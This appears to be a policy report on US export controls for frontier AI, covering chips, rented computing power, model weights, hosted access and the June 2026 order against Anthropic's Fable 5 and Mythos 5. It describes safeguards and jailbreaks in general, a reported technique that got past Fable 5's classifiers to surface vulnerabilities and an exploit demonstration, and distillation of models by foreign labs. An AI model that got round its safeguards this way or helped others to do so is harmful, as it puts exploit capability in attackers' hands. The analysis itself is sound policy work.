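# Export controls on frontier AI capabilities, and the choice between plurilateral and multilateral regimes

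## What export controls are and how frontier AI reaches foreign users

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad to certain destinations or users, or for certain uses. US export controls covered only military sales until the Second World War, when the government extended them to commercial goods (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Many of the difficult cases now involve dual-use items, which have a civilian purpose but can also help someone build or use weapons.

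Export controls traditionally apply to every recipient and serve non-proliferation or international security, while trade sanctions target one state or buyer to change its behaviour, according to Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In June 2026 they judged that the distinction had become less clear. Since 2018 the United States has restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China, partly to hold back China's military and partly to keep its own technological lead, and the Trump administration has also used controls as leverage in trade talks. China has responded since 2023 with controls on critical materials.

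Export controls have only recently covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, from giving any foreign person access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The main attempts to control AI so far are American, so the American procedure is the most important to know.

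### One shipment through the American system

In the United States, the State Department licenses arms exports, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to send servers containing advanced AI chips to a data centre company in Malaysia. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists the facts that determine the manufacturer's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does (financing a weapons programme, for instance).

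The manufacturer first checks whether the item is on a control list, a government's catalogue of the goods, software and technology whose export may need a licence, with a technical description of each. The American one is the Commerce Control List, where entry 3A090 covers advanced computing chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Exporters classify their own goods. They can ask BIS for a ruling, but an exporter that classifies an item wrongly still needs any licence the correct classification requires. Items within the EAR that match no entry are classed as EAR99. These are mostly low-technology or consumer goods and usually ship without a licence. The servers match 4A090, so the manufacturer next checks the destination.

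Most entries on the list give one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter checks those reasons against the destination on a chart of countries, and a mark in the relevant cell means the shipment needs a licence. BIS also sorts countries into groups whose members receive the same treatment under a given rule. Group D:5, for example, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

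Malaysia is not in that group. For years this might have reassured a shipper, but in November 2026 BIS issued a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS cited the risk of diversion, in which a lawfully exported item passes to a forbidden user or use. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, provided the exporter reports the sale. If the Malaysian data centre belongs to an American cloud company, then, the servers may not need a licence.

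An export can require a licence solely because of who the buyer is or how the item will be used. End-user controls apply to particular recipients. For example, a company on BIS's Denied Persons List may not receive American goods in breach of the order against it. End-use controls apply to particular purposes, as when an exporter knows that an ordinary pump will go into a chemical weapons plant. Because both kinds of control can apply to items that are not on any control list, they cover cases that regulators did not foresee when they wrote the lists.

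The November rule contains an end-use control that covers the servers if the exporter knows that the data centre, wherever it is, provides or will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Even if the operator is wholly Malaysian and the machines never leave Malaysia, the manufacturer must consider who the operator's customers are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers and to treat a refusal to supply enough information as a red flag that they must resolve before shipping. An operator that takes on such customers after delivery, even a year later, needs its own authorisation.

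Even when a licence is required, the manufacturer may qualify for a licence exception, which lets it ship without applying if certain conditions hold, although exceptions generally do not lift restrictions on particular users or uses. Otherwise it applies for a licence, and the result depends heavily on the review policy BIS has announced for that type of case. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse, while under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show why they should not. Case-by-case review falls between the two.

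BIS can therefore greatly loosen or tighten trade without changing the control list. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published that January, moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Exporters still needed a licence, but they now had a realistic chance of getting one.

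A relatively small percentage of US exports need a BIS licence, according to *Introduction to the Commerce Department Export Controls*, a booklet for exporters.

### Controls that reach past the border

US export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives the example of an Indian national with permanent residency in the United Kingdom. Showing controlled designs to her in the United States counts as an export to the UK. The definition covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the compiled form that machines run.

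An is-informed letter lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 took this form. Such a letter can cover a single product, but other companies have to guess how far its reasoning applies to them.

The foreign direct product rule gives the United States jurisdiction over certain goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* can bring a foreign-made item under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. An AI chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American-designed equipment may therefore need a US licence to go from Taiwan to a third country. In December 2024 BIS added new versions of the rule to impair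 certain countries' ability to produce the most advanced chips themselves.

### Three routes by which a model reaches a foreigner

A trained AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, so where the weights are held largely determines whether the developer can withdraw access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes a spectrum of release from models that outsiders cannot access to models that anyone may download and alter. An analysis of export controls needs only three positions on that spectrum.

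**Hosted access** means using a model that stays on its developer's or a cloud company's servers, so that only prompts and replies cross the border. Users can type into a chat window or have a program send requests through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own data) while the weights stay on the server.

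Here the supplier keeps the most power. It can close an account, block a country, change what the model will answer or switch the model off, and a single correction applies to every user. In June 2026 Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the two models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the service without warning and without a contractual remedy. But the supplier cannot recall replies it has already sent, so a user who has obtained a working piece of code, or many thousands of answers, keeps them.

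**Transferred weights** are copies of a model's weights that the developer sends to a chosen recipient abroad, such as a partner company or a foreign government that wants to run the model on its own machines. This most resembles an ordinary export, since a file is sent across a border. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put certain weights on the Commerce Control List for this reason, but BIS declined to enforce the rule and removed the entry in November 2026.

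How much access the developer can withdraw depends on who runs the computers. If a copy of the model sits in a foreign data centre that the developer operates, the developer can delete it, so the arrangement is close to hosted access. If the recipient runs its own machines, the developer can stop sending updates, end the contract and go to court, but in the meantime the copy keeps working and the recipient can pass it on. Control then depends on the recipient's honesty and security, and on the government with authority over the recipient.

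Foreign users can also obtain model weights through theft, which is worse because a thief is not bound by a contract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

**Published weights** are weights that the developer posts for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight models, and examples include Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Once the weights are published, the developer can do almost nothing to withdraw them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can still share it. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research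 Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest, on the grounds that the risks spread across borders and cannot be reversed.

Publication can also take software and technology outside the scope of the EAR, with exceptions such as some encryption software. The exporter may then not need to apply for a license.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and distillation

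A safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or using a filter to screen its replies. A jailbreak is a prompt, or series of prompts, designed to get past safeguards and obtain what the developer meant to withhold. Developers have made jailbreaks harder, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that their success rate was still relatively high. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), the June 2026 order came after reports of a bypass of this general kind.

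Safeguards matter to export control because they offer an alternative to refusing access. A developer could let foreigners use a model but block it from writing attack software, for example. Safeguards work best under hosted access, where the developer can watch for abuse and fix weaknesses as soon as it finds them. A user who has the weights can remove the refusals with a modest amount of further training on harmful examples. Some developers therefore filter dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that this resists such retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

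Distillation is training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities. It requires many of the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so a foreign user with hosted access can acquire part of a model's capability and keep it after the supplier closes the account.

### Acting alone, in a group or by consensus

A unilateral control is one that a single state imposes. A plurilateral control is one that a small, chosen group of supplier states coordinates outside any consensus regime. A multilateral regime is a standing arrangement in which many supplier states agree by consensus on common control lists and apply them through national law, as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do for conventional arms and related dual-use goods.

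Which of these arrangements, if any, suits frontier AI depends on several questions. What can a government actually control: chips, computing power, weights, or the use of a model? Does a foreigner's use of a hosted model count as an export? Which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify a control, and how should officials judge which countries and users pose a threat? If a comparable model is available elsewhere, does refusing an export still keep the capability from anyone? The answers affect what a consensus regime could agree to and what a smaller group of suppliers could achieve without one. Each arrangement must also catch those who break its rules and give its members some way of knowing whether other governments comply.

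## What can be controlled: chips, computing power, model weights and use of a model

A foreigner can gain access to frontier AI by buying the chips that train and run it, renting computing power, acquiring a model's weights, or using a model that stays on its developer's servers. Since 2022 the United States has tried to control all four routes. These attempts differ in what crosses the border, who must obtain the licence, what escapes control, and how much the government can undo afterwards.

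### Chips

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for sending advanced AI chips, and some of the equipment that makes them, to China. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, later explained why. BIS expected military and intelligence services to use advanced AI to speed up their decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and signals intelligence, and to watch citizens on a large scale. It also expected the chips to improve the calculations used to design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. BIS controlled the manufacturing equipment too, to keep those services from developing such capabilities with domestically made chips.

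The chip controls are based on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The strictest part of entry 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as chips above 1,600 whose performance is high enough relative to their area. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 16,000.

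BIS then widened the controls several times. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) formed part of a revision that changed the technical limits, added more countries, and required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Without that requirement, a Chinese company could have bought the chips through a foreign subsidiary, such as one in Singapore. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI chips, to the controls, along with more manufacturing tools and software.

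Some changes since then have loosened the controls. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review for China, asking applicants to show that the sale would not reduce the chip production available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. In July 2026, BIS approved the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there to receive advanced chips without a licence, according to its *News and Updates*.

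Export controls on chips apply when a physical object crosses a border, and whoever ships it needs the licence, whether that is the original exporter or a later owner sending it on to another country. A government cannot recall a chip after export, but it can refuse the next shipment, which matters because chips fail and faster ones replace them. Each chip also works in only one place at a time, so smugglers have to move many chips to assemble a large cluster. Under the controls of 2022 and 2023, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could apparently still rent time on them abroad, which was more convenient than smuggling them.

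### Model weights

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Earlier rules had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from China and other adversaries. The new rule covered large numbers of chips going to all other countries, and the models that could be trained on them, because an adversary might steal or buy a frontier model from any country that held one. The rule also had a commercial purpose, which the White House described in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as making sure that the world's AI "runs on American rails".

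For weights, the rule added a new entry to the Commerce Control List, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. It covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, unless the developer had published them. BIS chose the number of operations as its measure because developers fix it before training starts and because, for a given design, more computation generally yields a better model. How well it indicates danger is disputed. BIS reasoned that controlling models below 10^26 would achieve nothing, because their weights were already stored in data centres around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier.

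The rule contained two large exemptions from its licence requirement. The first covered published weights, however much computation had gone into them, and published models that someone had trained further, as long as the extra training stayed within 2×10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of publication to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for now. The second covered closed models less powerful than the strongest published one, since there would be little reason to steal them.

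The second exemption meant the threshold could move. Each stronger open-weight release, including one from a Chinese company, would have exempted more closed models from control. This is sensible if the aim is only to withhold what an adversary lacks, but it also gave foreign developers some influence over how much the American rule covered.

How a country fared under the rule depended on which of three groups it belonged to.

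| Group | Advanced chips | Closed weights above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence for companies based there, once the buyer certified how it would use the chips | No licence if the recipient met security conditions |
| Most other countries, such as India and Poland | Small orders exempt; larger ones licensed up to a national cap, or more for approved data centre operators | Presumption of denial |
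| Macau and the D:5 countries, including China | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

For model weights, where a company was headquartered mattered more than where the weights were stored. A British company could have kept a controlled model in a data centre in Brazil if it met the security conditions, but a Brazilian company doing the same would have needed a licence, which BIS would have reviewed under a presumption of denial.

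In the middle group of countries, any single buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year (about 1,700 H100s) under a licence exception. Above that, BIS would approve licences until the country had reached 790 million TPP (about 49,000 H100s) for 2025 to 2027 combined. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its country's cap doubled.

Data centre operators could install far more computing power if BIS vetted them in advance as "validated end users". A validated operator from the middle group could install up to 633 million TPP in a country at the start of 2025, rising to about 5 billion in 2027. BIS set these limits roughly a year behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need. Validated companies from the allied group could build almost anywhere, but had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power inside the group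 and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

The licence requirement for weights applied to anyone who sent them abroad, including a foreign developer re-exporting a model it had trained on chips under American jurisdiction. Since nobody can recall a copied file, BIS considered even one diversion, for example to a terrorist group, an extreme danger, and so presumed denial for most of the world. If a thief took weights from inside the United States, the rule made it illegal to export them but could do nothing more. It imposed no new limits on use through applications or APIs, because BIS wanted foreigners to keep using the best American models while the files stayed in secure places.

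The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced a rescission and told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. BIS also said it still had to publish a regulation to make the rescission formal, which it did only in November 2026. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out, the formal rescission took effect on 19 November and removed ECCN 4E091, the extension to foreign-made weights, the licence exceptions behind the country groups and the data centre programme.

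Many accounts date the rescission to May 2025. In a January 2026 House debate, for example, Representative Gabe Amo said that President Trump had rescinded the rule (*Remote Access Security Act*, Congressional Record, 2026). For those eighteen months the text stayed in the regulations while officials ignored it, which left exporters unsure what applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS had to issue guidance confirming that the 2023 requirement still covered Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they were (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). Even without ECCN 4E091, BIS can restrict transfers of weights through end-use and end-user controls.

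### Computing power

Renting computing power does not move chips across a border. A company in Shanghai can send data and instructions to a data centre in Malaysia and download the result, which may be a newly trained model. As BIS tightened the chip controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and much of the computing power went to Chinese customers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that renting could raise China's access to advanced AI computing power by about 60 per cent in 2026, if reports of the amount rented are right.

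BIS responded with "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre gives companies from Macau or the D:5 countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power. "Knowledge" here includes being aware that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

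Twelve million TPP is the maximum output of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits the calculation to TechCrunch. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, those chips could in theory perform 7.5×10^17 operations a second, or about 2.4×10^25 a year. At that rate, they would take more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of a chip's maximum speed. The 633 million TPP that the older rule would have allowed a validated operator at the start of 2025 could in theory do the same work in about a month.

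A Chinese company that stays under the threshold therefore cannot train a frontier model in any useful time on one such cluster. In a year at full speed, though, the cluster could do about as much extra training as the Diffusion Rule let anyone apply to a published model without a licence. Running a model takes much less computing power. Seven hundred and fifty H100s fill about 94 standard eight-chip servers, and a large open-weight model fits on one or two of them, so the company could run dozens of copies and serve many users at once.

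The threshold is nonetheless low, at less than half of what the earlier American Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a licence, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The firm expects more companies to cross the threshold.

Several provisions stop operators from getting round the number:

- **Linked data centres.** BIS adds up computing power across separate sites that share resources or workloads "as a unified whole", even if only a digital network connects them.
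- **Ownership.** As in the 2023 chip controls, the headquarters of the ultimate parent counts, wherever the subsidiary renting the chips may be.
- **Indirect access.** The rule also applies when an operator serves a customer from elsewhere that trains or supplies models for a company from a restricted country, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

One exclusion covers computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify.

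A data centre operator can need a licence of its own even if it had no part in importing the hardware. According to WilmerHale, this rule makes no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad, whereas the separate licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries, which applies to the chips whatever their use, does. BIS reviews applications for those five countries case by case, considering how well the country enforces export controls and works with American officials, as National Law Review reports, and it can add more countries. BIS has also said it may impose import restrictions or a lower export status on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

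Operators that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from restricted countries must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or risk losing future shipments. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman suggests that anything above 12 million TPP probably counts.

Rented computing power is easier to withdraw than chips or weights, since the operator can end the contract and the machines stay where they are. But a customer that has finished training keeps the model. The rule adds up capacity only within a data centre or across linked ones, so a company might avoid it by renting 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. This would help little with training one large model, which needs chips in constant communication, but would work well for running many copies of a finished one. The licence requirement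 covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States.

#### Does the law allow it?

It is unclear whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, and rented computing power is not obviously an item. BIS itself used to take that view, and Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions that reflect it. In 2009 BIS concluded that a cloud provider is not the exporter of data its customer creates and sends abroad. In 2011 it concluded that the provider therefore needs no deemed export licence for foreign IT staff who can see such data. In 2014 it concluded that letting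 customers run software in the cloud without downloading it is not an export of that software.

Members of Congress concluded that the law had to change. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the 2018 Act to "remote access", defined as a foreign person's access over a network to an item under American jurisdiction, where the Commerce Secretary finds that its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access", according to the Congressional Record. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced a Senate version with Ron Wyden, went further and said that BIS had no authority to require a licence in such cases. BIS had pressed for the bill, according to WilmerHale. The Senate has not passed it, and the sponsors will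 have to reintroduce it if the Senate does not do so before this Congress ends in January 2027.

Anyone who challenges the rule in court can quote all of these people. But BIS can reasonably reply that it is regulating the chips and their end use, and chips are plainly items. This reply is strongest for new shipments, since refusing to send servers to a data centre because of whom it will serve is an ordinary end-use control.

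BIS's legal authority over chips already abroad is less certain. It treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer. The 2018 Act gives this some support, since it defines such a transfer as a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. But the old advisory opinions treated the sale of computing power as a service outside the regulations. The 90-day deadline appears to have the weakest legal basis because, as WilmerHale observes, the rule does not identify the prohibition that those licences would lift.

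BIS also maintains that part of this is not new, because the 2023 rule already required a licence when a company from a restricted country was the exclusive or main remote user of a data centre's computing power. It has invited companies that broke that requirement to report themselves. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS's position may surprise companies that had built businesses assuming they needed no licence.

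The two versions of the Remote Access Security Act would settle these questions differently. The Senate text covers only renting basic computing infrastructure, and only by users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Hong Kong and Macau. IAPS considers this too narrow, since a company could avoid the law by training a model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software. The House text has neither limit and seems to include finished software that customers use online, such as chatbots, so it could give BIS power over the use of AI models as well as over the chips they run on.

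### Use of a model

Use of a model is the hardest of the four to control, because the supplier transfers nothing resembling an item and there is no shipment to inspect. A company exporting servers has a limited number of buyers and can investigate who owns them, whereas an AI developer may have millions of users and know little about most of them. In addition, no single answer from a model contains the capability that a government wants to withhold.

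The Diffusion Rule avoided these difficulties by controlling where weights were stored without restricting use of the models. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered "sending or taking" two models out of the United States, but did not make clear whether this included letting someone abroad use them without receiving the weights. Anthropic acted as though it did, but lawyers disagree about whether the existing regulations cover such hosted use.

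## Is foreign use of a model an export? The June 2026 order

The order to Anthropic was the first export control on access to a running AI model. The Commerce Department withdrew it after eighteen days, before a court could decide whether it was lawful, so the department could try the same reasoning on another developer.

### The order and its withdrawal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block that ability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

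At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed an "individually-validated license" for any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including deemed exports, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The restriction applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those Anthropic employed in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

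The order formally imposed a licence requirement, not a ban. But a licence of this kind covers particular transactions that officials have examined, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Anthropic also could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

Commerce eased its restrictions on Mythos 5 first, although it was the less protected model, presumably because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, to those partners' foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time.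 Fable 5 remained unavailable.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to the American organisations the government had approved, while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners at home and abroad. No licence requirement remained, so this limit depended on an understanding between the company and the government.

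In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms are not public, but Anthropic says it will let government testers examine important new models and their safeguards before release, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

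Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If it can tell foreigners from Americans, it could obey a similar order without cutting off its domestic customers. That would make such an order easier to impose and keep in place.

### Two accounts of the trigger

Neither side disputes that researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, or that the finding led to the order. They disagree about how serious the finding was and how Anthropic responded.

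*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak, which he associated with the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and reluctantly used export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

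Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. After reviewing the Amazon report with the government, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had left out.

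In its defence, Anthropic argued that this capability was not special. When it gave the same material to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

The company also argued that getting past a safeguard is different from obtaining what it protects. To leave a margin of safety around dangerous requests, Fable 5's classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and replies) also block many requests that are probably harmless. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique got through only requests within that margin. A "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once, would be much more serious, and no tester had found one.

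Some outside evidence favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and called the government's response "way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. However, Anthropic gave her the report and made the comparison between models itself. That comparison shows that the vulnerabilities in the report were within reach of weaker models, but not what the same technique might have got Fable 5 to do on harder targets.

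The government has said less about its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Asked who did the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both claims could be true, since strong safeguards may still be inadequate if a single failure would be grave enough, but Commerce has not made that argument publicly.

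Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It is still disputed whether the company had refused to make a similar fix before the order, and whether the government had given it enough information to attempt one.

### The legal argument

Lutnick relied on two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the EAR. It lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve, or be diverted to, the military intelligence services of certain countries. To stop an ordinary foreigner from typing a question into Fable 5, Commerce needs four premises:

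1. An AI model is an item under the export rules.
2. Letting someone use a hosted model releases it to them.
3. Releasing it to a foreign national is an export.
4. The military-intelligence clause covers every foreigner.

Legal opinion became more sceptical as details emerged. On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework "facially plausible". With the text available, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

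#### A model is an item

The EAR apply to goods, software and technology, and "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, such as a blueprint for a machine. In his letter, Lutnick named the two models but did not specify which other items they were necessary for. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, believes Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

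Commerce can answer that a model consists of weights and software, and that a company sending those abroad would clearly be exporting them. Rozenshtein agrees that the weights are the clearest case. Commerce also did not need an entry on the control list, because section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR. This helped Commerce, since BIS was not enforcing ECCN 4E091, the entry for weights.

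A second objection is that the EAR exclude published technology and software, and Fable 5 was on sale to the public. Commerce could reply that Anthropic sold access to the model without publishing it, since no customer could copy the weights or pass them on. But that reply creates a difficulty for Commerce. If customers never received the model, it is hard to see how Anthropic released it to them. If they did receive it, Anthropic released it to the general public, and the exclusion more plausibly applies. Mythos 5 doesn't raise this problem because only a few partners ever had access to it.

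#### Hosted access releases the model

The weakest premise is that using a model releases its technology to the user. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology inside it, and that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 on cloud computing support the same view. For users abroad, Commerce could instead say that Anthropic was "sending" the model out of the country, but the model stays on the server and only the answer is sent to the user.

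The best counterargument is that access may eventually, through distillation, give foreign users much of what the weights contain. Anthropic can hardly dismiss this, because it has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting capabilities from Claude this way.

Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something close to the original source code from object code, though the process is difficult and inefficient. If that possibility does not make access to object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release.

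The analogy is good but not decisive, since distillation has become a regular practice and may be easier than reverse engineering a large program. The more serious problem for Commerce is the order's breadth. Because distillation takes a huge number of questions, it might justify limiting bulk use or closing the accounts of particular laboratories, but it does not explain why a Canadian engineer who asks Fable 5 to find a bug has received the model.

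Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, in which the model's answers are the controlled technology. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user instructions for building a cyberattack tool, and such tools are subject to the EAR, the answer may count as information necessary to develop a controlled item. The answer would clearly be released, since the user can read it. Oddly, under this theory, use of the same model would be an export of technology in one conversation and not in the next.

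Lutnick's letter instead covered the models as a whole, without identifying dangerous answers or the controlled items they might help to make. To justify a blanket ban, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreigners, so the legal question again depends on the disputed jailbreak. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has requested yet are at most potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

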